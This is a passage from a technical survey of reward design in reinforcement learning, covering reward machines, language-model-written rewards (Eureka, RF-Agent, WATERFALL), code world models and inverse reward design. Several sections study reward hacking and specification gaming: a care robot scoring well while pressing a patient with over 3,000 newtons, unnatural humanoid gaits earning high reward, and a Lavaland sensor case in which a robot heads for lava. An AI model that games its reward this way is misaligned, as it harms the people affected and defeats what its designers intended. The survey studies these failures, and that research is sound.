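| Breaking a decoration in $u_0$ | $0 + 0.9 = 0.9$ |
| Breaking a decoration or delivering in $u_1$ | $0 + 1 = 1$ |

The shaping reward adds the same total, 0.9, to every policy, so the best policy stays the best. An agent can earn 0.9 by breaking a decoration, but it also collects $0.09 / (1 - 0.9) = 0.9$ if it wanders forever without coffee, and a total of 0.9 if it delivers the coffee, on top of the delivery's own reward of 1. An agent that hasn't yet learned this may still favor breaking decorations. Toro Icarte and colleagues would have liked to give bad endings a different potential, but the guarantee requires all endings to have the same one.

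When the agent stores its values in a table, the baseline, CRM and shaping are all guaranteed to learn an optimal policy, but HRM is not. None of them has this guarantee when a neural network replaces the table.

### Gains in the experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the methods in five settings, the last two of which use the same simulated robot. In each case, the baseline was the same learning algorithm with the stage added to the agent's state.

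| Setting | Baseline algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | Q-learning | CRM soon solved all four optimally, far ahead of the baseline. HRM was faster at first but ended below the optimum. |
| Crafting game on a grid, ten tasks | Q-learning | Same order, with a much larger gap to the baseline |
| Steering a ball to touch coloured balls in order, ten tasks | Double DQN | CRM reached the best policies |
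| Simulated cheetah running laps between two points | DDPG | About 9 laps per episode with CRM, 6 with HRM. The baseline did no better than chance. |
| Simulated cheetah running to a distant point | DDPG | HRM got there in under 90 steps. CRM took 120 in some runs and was unreliable. |

The two cheetah tasks show when each method works well. To run laps well, the cheetah has to brake before it reaches the turning point. It learned to do this with CRM, but with HRM it ran at full speed to the turning point and overshot. CRM also benefited when the cheetah reached one turning point while trying to reach the other. In the run to a distant point, the cheetah is rewarded only in the last of six stages, and only at the far end of the track. CRM therefore seldom gets a reward from imagining the cheetah in other stages, whereas HRM rewards its lower-level policies at every marker on the way.

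On the lap task, the baseline ran for 30 million steps, which took more than three days, and still found nothing better than a random policy. CRM found rewards there that the baseline might never have found, so its advantage was more than speed. Shaping helped CRM and Q-learning on the two grids but not in the continuous settings.

CRM saves experience but takes more computing time. In the crafting game with all ten tasks, it took 49 minutes and the baseline took 1.3 minutes. With the coloured balls, it took 23 hours and the baseline took 3 hours. The extra computation is worthwhile for a physical robot, whose steps are slow and wear it out, but less clearly so for a fast simulator.

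### What a machine cannot express or settle

A reward machine has a fixed number of stages, so its memory is limited. It can reward an agent for bringing three coffees, using one stage for each, but it can't reward the agent for returning as many cups as it took if that number has no upper limit. Formally, the machine can distinguish only histories that regular expressions can describe. Varricchione and colleagues proposed pushdown reward machines in 2025 to extend this range.

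Somebody also has to write a labelling function for every new environment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) remove this requirement by using formulas on the machine's transitions to test the agent's raw observations directly. In their experiments, this gave the same results as existing reward machine methods.

Another limit is that the machine conveys the reward as written, including its mistakes. If the programmer leaves the decorations out, the agent learns sooner to walk over them. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines in general don't solve this problem.

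A reward machine wouldn't have helped much in CoinRun either. "Get the coin" has a single stage, so CRM couldn't have generated experience for other stages. The event "coin" would have occurred only at the right-hand end of each training level, so the policy could still have learned to run to the right. A machine does specify the order of a task's parts, so an agent that receives the stage as an input doesn't have to infer from rewards whether coffee or delivery comes next.

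### Machines written by language models

Writing the machine and the labelling function takes expertise. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o write both from a description of the task and a picture of the environment. One copy of the model proposes a machine, Python code to detect its events, and a short instruction for each stage. Another copy criticizes the proposal, and they repeat this for several rounds. A person can replace the critic.

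The agent receives the current stage's instruction as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the instruction's meaning. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar embeddings, so what the agent learns for one carries over to the other. The agent earns a small reward for completing each stage, in addition to the task's own reward.

In three hard mazes with keys, doors and blocked passages, an agent with such a machine came close to a perfect score. The same algorithm without a machine, an agent with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself all made no progress. In a Minecraft-like 3D game, the agent had to collect wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. It learned the whole sequence with the machine and hardly any of it without. An agent trained on two tasks also solved a third that combined familiar subtasks, given only a new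 machine for it. Most of these comparisons measure how useful it is to know the stages, since the other agents had to discover them.

People still had to correct some of the machines. One didn't account for the agent dropping a key after picking it up. Another gave too few intermediate rewards until a person suggested rewarding the agent for passing through doors. For the robot-arm tasks, the model chose sensible events to reward but poor reward values, and the arm learned to grasp an object without moving it. A person then rescaled the rewards. The machines for the Minecraft-like game and for 1,000 small grid tasks needed no human help, though another language model judged whether the grid machines were correct.

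Rewards for completing stages can change which policy is best. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that they won't if no loop through the stages has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds anything the agent could collect without finishing. In one machine, picking up a key gives a reward of 0.1 and losing it gives a reward of -0.1, so the total for that loop is zero.

Their proof is only a sketch, and it ignores discounting. Suppose the shortest route to the goal takes 20 steps, and the machine gives a reward of 0.1 for picking up a key that the agent doesn't need. Fetching the key adds two steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour lowers the value of a final reward of 1 by about 0.016, while the key adds more than 0.08. The agent should therefore fetch the useless key, even though both conditions hold. Rewards computed by potential shaping would avoid this.

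### When the event detectors make mistakes

In a real building, the labelling function would rely on sensors or image classifiers, which make errors. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, show how much this matters even with a good sensor. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't, and the building has 108 squares, two of them with coffee. If the agent could be in any square and the sensor goes off, the probability that it has found coffee is

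$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

The agent therefore shouldn't simply move on to $u_1$. In the Prob-IRM method, it keeps a probability for each stage and gives these probabilities to its policy as input. The probabilities can rise too far. If the agent stays in the same square and the sensor goes off twice more, the probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, as if each reading were independent evidence.

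Prob-IRM also learns the reward machine. It collects event records from successful, failed and unfinished episodes, and a logic program searches for a small machine that classifies most of them correctly. The search can leave some records unexplained, so a few sensor errors don't force it to add spurious stages. The agent must know for certain whether each episode succeeded.

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM with sensors whose detections were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. In most experiments, only the sensor for the first event was unreliable. In the office, Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a perfect handmade machine, except on the longest task at 80%. An earlier method that treats every detection as correct did well there with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. A network with memory but no machine failed on all the office tasks. With 80% sensors, the Prob-IRM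 agent learned to visit up to three places in order, but it began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five, because error-free records become too rare as tasks get longer.

A learned machine can also leave out part of the task. Suppose the only way into the office is past the coffee station. Every successful record then contains both events, and the smallest machine that fits has a single transition, for reaching the office. The omission wouldn't show in that building, but if there were a second door, an agent following this machine could arrive without coffee. This is the same ambiguity as in CoinRun, and it arises because the agent has to infer the machine, whereas a programmer writing it by hand would have included the coffee.

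### Which structure makes sparse rewards learnable

It would be natural to conclude that reward machines help because they make rewards more frequent. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, show that frequency isn't enough. Their agents had to find an invisible path across a grid. Each step off the path sent the agent back to the start, so it had to remember which steps had failed. The researchers kept the task the same and changed only the reward. The table gives success rates for two kinds of memory network, RetNet and the older GRU, and for RetNet with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar observations:

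| Reward | GRU | RetNet | RetNet with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for success only | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| The same, with a small penalty for each step off the path | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Frequent rewards for progress along the path | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Equally frequent rewards for returning to known squares | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Frequent rewards for the wrong steps were worse than rare rewards, although they didn't change the best policy. The tiny penalty didn't change it either, but every agent without a bonus failed completely because it learned to avoid the mistakes it needed to make to find the path. Malegaonkar and colleagues use reward machines to describe the difference. A reward gives no direct help with memory if a machine can reproduce the expected return without keeping the part of the history the task requires.

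In *What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) look for useful structure in the reward values rather than in the stages of a task. They write the reward function as a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. If the agent knows nothing about the table, and a visit reveals its reward only with probability $p$, the number of samples it needs grows at least in proportion to $|S||A|/p$. For the grid robot, with 32 combinations of state and action and one visit in 320 revealing the reward, that is on the order of 10,000 visits.

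Far fewer samples can be enough if the table is approximately low-rank, meaning every row is a mixture of the same few patterns. In the simplest case, one action always earns twice as much as another, so a sample of either gives the value of both. The researchers' algorithm, PAMC, uses this assumption to fill in the missing entries. Because the agent's policy determines which entries it sees, PAMC gives more weight to samples from rarely visited combinations. Where an estimate is too uncertain, the agent ignores it and explores.

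On 26 Atari games, PAMC averaged 1.42, where 1 is human level, compared with 1.25 for DrQ-v2, a standard method. Without the extra weighting, PAMC averaged 1.15. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot whose rewards don't have this structure, PAMC was no better than the method it was compared with.

The recovery theorem covers only the low-rank part of the table. The agent can't infer an isolated reward, like the 1 for delivering coffee, from the other entries, so it has to come across the reward or be told about it. The accuracy of the filled-in values also depends on the assumption used to infer them, whereas a reward machine gives the agent the programmer's rule.

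## Language models that read rules and environment code

A reward machine specifies which events earn an agent reward, but somebody has to write it in a restricted form. Most of what people have written about tasks is in ordinary text or code, such as rulebooks, research papers and the source code of simulators, which large language models can read. Some systems use a language model to infer the rules and scoring of a world that already has a reward. Others use one to write a new reward function for a task that somebody describes.

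SPRING, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early example of a system that reads about a game before playing it. It plays Crafter, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and earns a reward for each new achievement. GPT-4 first reads the source text of the paper that introduced the game. At each step it receives a description of the screen and answers a fixed series of questions, and its last answer determines the action. Without any training in the game, SPRING outperformed reinforcement learning agents that had trained for a million steps. Those agents had to unlock an achievement by chance before they could learn that it earned a reward.

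SPRING never writes down a reward function, so nobody can test whether it has interpreted the scoring correctly. Later systems have the model write its interpretation of the scoring as a program.

### Preferring programs in which reward is reachable

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that uses GPT-4 to write a Python program in two parts. One part, $\hat{T}$, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The other, $\hat{R}$, takes a transition and a goal in words, such as "pick up the ball", and returns the reward and whether the episode is over. A planner uses the program to choose actions.

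The program has to meet two conditions. It must fit the data, which means predicting every stored transition $(s, a, r, s')$ exactly, including its reward:

$$\hat{T}(s, a) = s' \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{R}(s, a, s') = r$$

It must also be optimistic. According to the program, some sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ must lead from the episode's starting state through $s_1, \dots, s_n$ to the goal, with a positive reward at the end:

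$$\hat{R}(s_{n-1}, a_n, s_n) > 0$$

The second condition, optimism, matters most for an agent that has received only zero rewards. A program in which the reward is always zero fits that agent's data perfectly, but it gives the planner no reward to seek. This program fails the optimism condition, so GPT-4 has to invent a reward that the agent could get. If the goal is to open a door with a key and the agent has never found the key, the program might reward touching the key. The agent then finds the key while pursuing that reward. When touching it earns nothing, GPT-4 has to revise the program to fit the new transition.

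Tang and colleagues prove that the agent reaches its goal within $D \times (K + 1)$ actions. $D$ is the greatest distance between any two states. $K$ is the size of the largest set of observations in which, for each observation, some program gets that one wrong and all the others right. Suppose the grid robot knows how it moves but not where the reward is, and considers eight programs, one for each square other than its starting square. Entering a square and receiving nothing rules out exactly one program, so $K$ is 8. No two squares are more than four moves apart, so the bound is $4 \times 9 = 36$ actions. Trying the squares one after another would take at most 32 actions.

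The proof assumes that every action has one certain outcome, that the true rules are among the programs considered, and that the agent always has a program that meets both conditions. To find such a program, GPT-4 writes a first version from a random selection of stored transitions, then corrects it using transitions that it got wrong. A search algorithm chooses which version to correct next, favouring those that fit more of the data and those that have been revised less often.

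In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the agent built its program from its first 50 actions. The program also worked in levels with more boxes, although the planner couldn't solve very hard ones. Deep reinforcement learning took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Optimism made little difference in Sokoban, because random moves already earn some reward.

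The optimism condition, which requires the reward to be reachable, mattered more in Minigrid, a set of grid tasks with keys, doors and written goals. Agents that started without code from earlier tasks needed it to solve the harder tasks. It also helped agents follow new instructions. An agent that had learned how keys and doors work could follow the instruction to open a door without further practice. When the researchers had GPT-4 write a reward for each new instruction without this condition, the agent struggled because nothing corrected GPT-4's mistakes.

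The optimism condition rules out rewards that an agent could never collect, but it doesn't rule out a reward for the wrong thing if the agent can collect it. In CoinRun, for example, a reward for reaching either the coin or the end of the level would satisfy the condition, since the agent can reach both.

### From a rulebook to a playable program

Researchers call programs of this kind code world models, a term that *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) also uses for its general framework. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended the idea to two-player games, including games with dice or hidden cards. Their agent learns a new game as follows:

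1. It plays five games with random moves and records the states, the legal moves, what each player saw and the rewards.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules and the recordings. It writes functions for the legal moves, the result of a move, chance events, what each player sees, the end of the game and the reward.
3. Each recorded step becomes a set of tests. The program must produce the same next state, observations, legal moves and reward, without crashing.
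4. When a test fails, the model receives the program and the error message and writes a corrected version. This continues until every test passes or the model has used up its 500 attempts.
5. To choose a move, a planner simulates 1,000 continuations inside the program and spends more of them on moves that have gone well.

In card games, the planner also has to guess the hidden cards, so the language model writes another function that proposes a complete history of the game that fits what the player has seen. The system tests this function by replaying the proposed history in the program and checking that the player would have seen the same things.

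The researchers gave their opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, the same rules and recordings. They also tested their agent against the same planner with the game's real code. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, a draw or a loss, with 200 games per pairing. Accuracy is the share of steps in new games that the program predicted correctly, and the results are the agent's wins, draws and losses:

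| Game | Accuracy | Against Gemini | Wins by forfeit | Against the real code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–0–185 |
| Connect four | 100% | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–0–103 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5–195–0 | 0 | 0–200–0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 182–1–17 | 0 | 125–0–75 |
| Generalized chess (new) | 100% | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–73–60 |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 166–8–26 | 16 | 17–173–10 |
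| Hand of war (new) | 98.14% | 68–14–118 | 16 | 51–16–133 |

A player forfeits if it attempts an illegal move or doesn't produce a valid one in time, and the players can't see a list of legal moves. The wins in backgammon and chess therefore mainly show that a program kept track of legal moves better than Gemini did. The connect four results are better evidence of stronger play.

High accuracy on single steps does not guarantee that an agent will play well, and the last column shows how much a program's errors might weaken its play. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two planners as similarly good, but in backgammon their agent lost 185 of 200 games to the planner with the real code. Either the program's rare errors matter a lot or something else weakened the agent. In Hand of war, it lost most of its games even to an opponent that moved at random.

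The other three games have numerical payoffs. The agent did clearly better than Gemini at bargaining, while its results in a small version of poker varied widely. In gin rummy, the program predicted only 75–79% of new steps correctly after 500 attempts. The agent beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited nearly every game, and the agent itself forfeited 94% of its games against the planner with the real code. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the scoring is the cause, so the reward seems to have been among the hardest parts of this game to write. A player who ends a round lays out sets of cards, the opponent may add to them, and the program must then count the leftover cards and check for an exception that reverses the result.

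Later work reduces the compute needed to produce such programs. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) uses smaller models to write them, with one function that returns each player's payoff at the end of the game. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that people can inspect, replay and check a finished program separately from the model that wrote it.

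### Eureka: writing a reward for a stated task

In the game experiments, the reward already existed and the model had to reproduce it. For many robot tasks there is a measure of success, such as whether a cabinet is open, but an agent that receives only this measure as its reward learns slowly or not at all. In 2023, Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, which has a language model write a more helpful reward function:

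1. The model reads a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that computes the agent's observations. The code tells it which quantities exist and what they are called.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions. Each returns a total reward and the separate components that make up the total.
3. A reinforcement learning agent trains on each candidate.
4. The system measures each trained agent with the task score, a separate function written by people.
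5. The candidate whose agent scores highest survives. The model receives its code and a report of how the task score, the episode length and each component changed during training.
6. The model writes a new batch based on this candidate, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the task is to make a four-legged robot called Ant run as fast as possible. The code contains variables for the robot's velocity and which way is up, so the model might write a reward of forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright. If the report shows that the bonus stayed near 0.98 throughout training, the agent learned nothing from it, and the model should rewrite or remove it. If the bonus is a hundred times larger than the speed term, the agent may learn to stand still.

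The original 2023 version of Eureka used GPT-4. On 29 simulated robot tasks, its rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts in 83% of cases, with an average improvement of 52%. Eureka selects the best candidate reward in every round using a task score written by people, so this result doesn't show that it can work out what people want. Its advantage is finding a reward that is easy to learn from.

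### Searching a tree of rewards

Eureka develops only its best candidate reward function, so it discards weak ones that might have become good after further changes. *RF-Agent* keeps every candidate in a tree and decides which to develop next using the same kind of search that chooses moves in board games. The language model can change a candidate's components or only their weights, combine it with high-scoring candidates, reason about the sequence of changes that led to it, or try something completely different. Until training produces useful scores, the search also relies on the model's own estimate of how promising a reward function is.

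The researchers ran Eureka again with newer models and gave both methods 80 reward functions per task. In the table, 0 corresponds to training directly on the task score and 1 to a reward function by human experts. The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out one task, opening a cabinet:

| Method and model | Average over seven tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
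| Eureka, GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Eureka, GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The cabinet distorts the average because the experts' reward scored only 0.11 there, barely above the 0.04 from training on the task score. Dividing by this small gap turns RF-Agent's score of 0.79 into almost 11. Without the cabinet, RF-Agent still leads, but only modestly with the stronger model. It did better on ten harder tasks for two robot hands, where each method tried up to 512 reward functions. On several tasks that human experts had handled well, such as removing a bottle cap, Eureka reached less than half of the experts' success rate, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded it.

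Training takes far more resources than reading. For the Ant task, the language model cost $0.32 with RF-Agent and $0.18 with Eureka. Running RF-Agent took an average of nine hours per task on a server with four graphics cards, and 40 hours for the two-handed tasks.

### Replacing the task score with a vision model

*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, November 2026) removes both the task description and the task score. The language model receives images of the environment and the same observations and actions as the agent, but no goal, reward code or success rate. The model writes ten reward functions, each in the style of a different persona so that they vary, and several agents train on each function.

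At regular intervals, a vision model compares two candidates at a time from recordings of their agents and picks the one whose agent seems to be making better progress. The comparisons form a Swiss tournament, which pairs candidates with similar records. The language model then keeps, drops or rewrites each candidate, or decides that the task is finished.

The researchers tested WATERFALL on three mazes and a robot arm. In one maze, the agent has to find a key, unlock a second chamber, pick up a mirror and defeat a guardian to reach a chest, while a decoy chest near the start ends the episode. In the harder versions, the agent learns about some objects only after it has uncovered them. WATERFALL outperformed every method it was compared with in these versions, including Eureka, which received a goal description and success rates. Across all the experiments, WATERFALL trained for 9.9 billion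 steps and Eureka for 44.7 billion, partly because WATERFALL could drop candidates and stop early. Its language and vision models cost $228, compared with $96 for Eureka's.

The vision model judged candidates fairly reliably in the one maze where the researchers measured its accuracy. With three recordings per candidate, it picked the more successful candidate in 169 of 180 comparisons. In the main experiments, the system signalled 11 times that it had finished, and in ten of these cases most agents trained on the chosen reward could do the task. When candidates were assessed individually instead of compared, the system stopped after a million steps without solving the task.

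Nobody states the goal to the vision model, but it receives strong hints about what success looks like, so these results don't show that the system discovered the goal from observations alone. Triantafyllidis and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour can fit several objectives and that the vision model relies on prior knowledge. Keys usually open doors and chests usually hold prizes. In the robot task, a traffic light turns from red to yellow and then green as the arm presses the right buttons.

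### What reading supplies and what sampling still supplies

Each of these systems gets some of its information by reading and the rest by running something:

| System | What the model reads | What comes from running | What decides whether a reward is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | A goal in words | Transitions with their rewards | Rewards received |
| Code world models | The rules of the game | Five recorded games | Recorded rewards, where they exist |
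| Eureka and RF-Agent | A task description and observation code | Trained agents and their task scores | A score function written by people |
| WATERFALL | The format of observations and actions | Trained agents and recordings of them | A vision model's judgement |

Reading can supply information about situations the agent has never reached. A rulebook can give the value of a win before the agent has won a game, and a variable called `goal_pos` in a robot's environment code suggests what matters in the task. GRACE infers reward code from demonstrations instead, so it has to get this information from an expert's behaviour, with help from its language model's prior knowledge. Sampling is still needed to check whether the model's interpretation is correct and, in Eureka and its successors, to test whether an agent can learn from the reward.

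A planner with a program that correctly encodes the game's rules can try moves there instead of sampling rewards from the real game, which is why the game-playing agent needed only five recorded games. Eureka has no such program for its robots and instead trains agents in an existing simulator, with a separate training run for each candidate reward function.

### Wrong or incomplete rules

The tests of a code world model expose a mistake in the rules only if the recorded games include a situation where the mistake matters. Suppose the rules of tic-tac-toe wrongly stated that a draw counts as a win for the second player. With random moves, about 12.7% of games end in a draw, so the chance that five recorded games include no draws is $0.873^5$, or about 51%. The program would then pass every test and still have the wrong reward. The mistake would affect a larger share of games in actual play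 than in the recordings, because good players usually draw against each other. In the experiment, 195 of the 200 games against Gemini were draws.

WorldCoder keeps adding transitions and revising its program as it plays, so it would find the mistake after its first draw. Lehrach and colleagues could do the same but chose to write the program once, before play, for efficiency.

Source code is more precise than a rulebook because it determines exactly what reward the agent will receive, but it can differ from what people intended. In one of the tasks used for *RF-Agent*, the description asks two robot hands to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The task score is 1 if the kettle's spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. A model that reads only the description might reward tilting the kettle, but the search would favour any reward that brings the spout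 close. A model that also read the score function could notice the difference, but it would have to decide which goal people intended, because the code doesn't specify that.

### Code too large to read

None of these systems reads all of a large program. Eureka and RF-Agent receive only an excerpt, and the programs WorldCoder writes are a few hundred lines long. With larger software, a person or a search tool has to choose the relevant parts. If a penalty for collisions is in a file the model doesn't read, the model will describe the reward without it, and the excerpt won't show that anything is missing.

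Even complete code may not reveal which situations earn a high reward. If the reward function calls a physics engine or an image classifier, a model can't tell from the code which movements or images will score well. It would have to run the code, though reading it first can help the model choose which inputs to try. In the cabinet task, the score function checks whether the cabinet's position is greater than 0.39. A model that has read this line can query the function at 0.38 and 0.40, while an agent that explores at random may never open the cabinet far enough to find the threshold. Short rules can be difficult too. The model had the full rules of gin rummy and still couldn't write correct code for the game.

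### Recalling a known game or inferring a new one

A language model that seems to infer a game's rules may only be remembering them. Sokoban dates from 1982, and Tang and colleagues think GPT-4 almost certainly knew it. They offer two pieces of evidence that memory doesn't explain everything. First, GPT-4 solved only 15% of basic levels when it chose the moves itself. This shows that knowing the rules isn't enough to play well, but GPT-4 could still have written them from memory and left the playing to the planner. The second test is more informative, because the researchers added pairs of teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and the agent learned this rule too.

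Lehrach and colleagues invented four games for which no source code existed online. The programs that the language model wrote for these games predicted 98–100% of new steps correctly. Its worst program was for gin rummy, a well-known game with complicated rules, so complicated rules were a bigger obstacle than unfamiliar ones. However, the model had the rules of the new games in its prompt, so the experiment tests whether it can turn unfamiliar rules into code, not whether it can infer them from play.

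*RF-Agent* tests reward writing on two new tasks for the Ant robot: lying on its back, and running to a checkpoint and returning. Training on Eureka's rewards gave scores of 0.64 and 0.52, and training on RF-Agent's gave 0.73 and 0.82. Training directly on the task score gave 0.12 and 0.05. Only the goals were new, since the robot and its code were familiar.

Remembering a game can mislead a model when the goal has changed. If three in a row lost in a version of tic-tac-toe and the rules didn't mention this, a model that remembered the usual game would write a reward with the wrong sign. Tests against recorded games would correct this almost at once, because nearly nine in ten random games have a winner and the reward would fail on each of them. A system like WATERFALL couldn't run these tests, since it never receives the game's own reward. Its vision model would probably keep preferring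 agents that get three in a row.

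## Inverse reward design: treating the written reward as evidence

An agent that has correctly read all of its reward code knows what earns reward but may still not know what its designers want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of systems in which language models write rewards, includes some clear cases of this. A simulated care robot scored well on the benchmark's own reward for scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. On two tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward. Two researchers watched recordings of these nine and judged them all unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. The code does reward these behaviours, so reading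 it more carefully wouldn't have helped.

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. If a designer tests a robot only on grass and dirt, the finished reward is good evidence of what they want there but poor evidence of what they want on lava. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent should treat the written reward as an observation about the true reward and interpret it in light of the environment it was written for. They compare this with how people understand language. If someone says some of the apples are red, we infer that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all".

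### From the written reward to the true one

The method's central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. Suppose that a reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares on a route. A route $\xi$ with feature counts $\phi(\xi)$ then earns $w^\top \phi(\xi)$ in total, where $w$ is the list of weights. A designer whose true weights are $w^*$ writes the weights $\tilde{w}$ with probability

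$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde{\phi}\right), \qquad \tilde{\phi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]$$

Here $\tilde{M}$ is the training environment without its rewards, and $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})$ is the probability that a robot with the written weights takes route $\xi$ there, so $\tilde{\phi}$ contains the robot's average feature counts. The number $\beta$ sets how good the designer is at choosing a reward. This is the Boltzmann model from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), except that the person's action is to write a reward function.

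Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some weights $w$ are the true ones:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde{Z}(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}(v)\right) dv$$

$P(w)$ is the prior. In the normalising term $\tilde{Z}(w)$, $v$ ranges over all the weights the designer could have written, and $\tilde{\phi}(v)$ is what the robot would have done with them. The term measures how well these alternatives would have served a designer whose true weights were $w$. It is hard to compute because each alternative requires solving a separate planning problem, and there may be infinitely many alternatives.

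Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first samples a limited number of alternatives. The second plans once with the written reward in the training environment, treats the resulting behaviour as if it came from $\beta$ expert demonstrations, and runs ordinary IRL on them. The second approximation works because the method uses the written reward only as evidence about which behaviour is good in training.

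### A designer who forgot about lava

Suppose a robot knows that each square of dirt has a true reward of −1. It considers −1 and −3 equally likely for grass, and −10, 0 and 10 equally likely for lava. The training environment has a short route over two squares of dirt and two of grass, and a long route over six squares of dirt. The designer writes −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, and leaves out lava, which therefore gets 0. A robot that maximizes this reward takes the long route. If the designer had written −1 for grass, it would have taken the short one.

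With $\beta = 1$, the two possibilities for grass compare as follows:

| True reward for grass | Long route | Short route | Probability of writing a reward that leads to the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −6 | −8 | $e^{-6} / (e^{-6} + e^{-8}) = 0.88$ |
| −1 | −6 | −4 | $e^{-6} / (e^{-6} + e^{-4}) = 0.12$ |

The probability that grass is really worth −3 therefore rises from 50% to 88%. The rise comes entirely from the denominators, which play the role of $\tilde{Z}(w)$. The numerators are equal because the long route has no grass, so it is worth −6 in both rows.

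Neither route has any lava, so the table is the same whether lava is worth −10, 0 or 10. Each value keeps its prior probability of one third. The 0 in the designer's code doesn't make a true value of 0 any more likely, because the robot would have behaved the same way in training with any other number there.

### Planning with an uncertain reward

The robot now moves to a new place, where the direct route to its target crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava. The route around the lava crosses seven squares of dirt.

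| Plan | If lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava | −13 | −3 | 7 | −3 | −13 |
| Go around | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

A robot that obeys the written reward uses the middle column and crosses the lava. A robot that maximizes the average over the possible rewards also crosses it, because averaging discards the uncertainty. A risk-averse robot that maximizes the worst case goes around the lava.

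An agent can also be cautious to varying degrees. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that has learned from demonstrations but is still uncertain about its reward. Crossing a tile of unknown reward has an expected return of 8.0 and avoiding it has 5.2, so the agent crosses if it maximizes expected return. If it instead maximizes expected return minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the agent goes around.

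The plan that worst-case planning chooses depends on the reference point, meaning what is scored as zero. Suppose the robot measures every plan relative to crossing the lava. Crossing then always scores 0, while going around scores 6, −4 or −14, depending on the lava's value. Because the worst score for going around is −14, the robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average feature counts from the training environment worked best. With this reference point, a robot that is very unsure tries to match what it would have done in training. They expect the best reference point to vary between applications.

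### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a set of gridworld maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They counted how often a robot entered lava when it obeyed the written reward and when it combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning. They simulated the designer, so the experiments don't show how well the assumption fits real people.

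In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. Another version modelled reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but at test time the first read lava as grass and the second read it as the target. A robot that relies on the second sensor heads for the lava. Inverse reward design treats rewards based on either sensor as equally likely, so the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors identify. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava much less often than the robot that followed the written reward.

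The harder versions had no lava indicator. Each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The simulated designer either fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the known terrains or trained a classifier and assigned a reward to each label. With the linear reward, the results were about as good as in the simple versions. The classifier made the task much harder for every method, because it was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. Inverse reward design still reduced the number of runs that ended in lava.

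### Designers who make other kinds of mistakes

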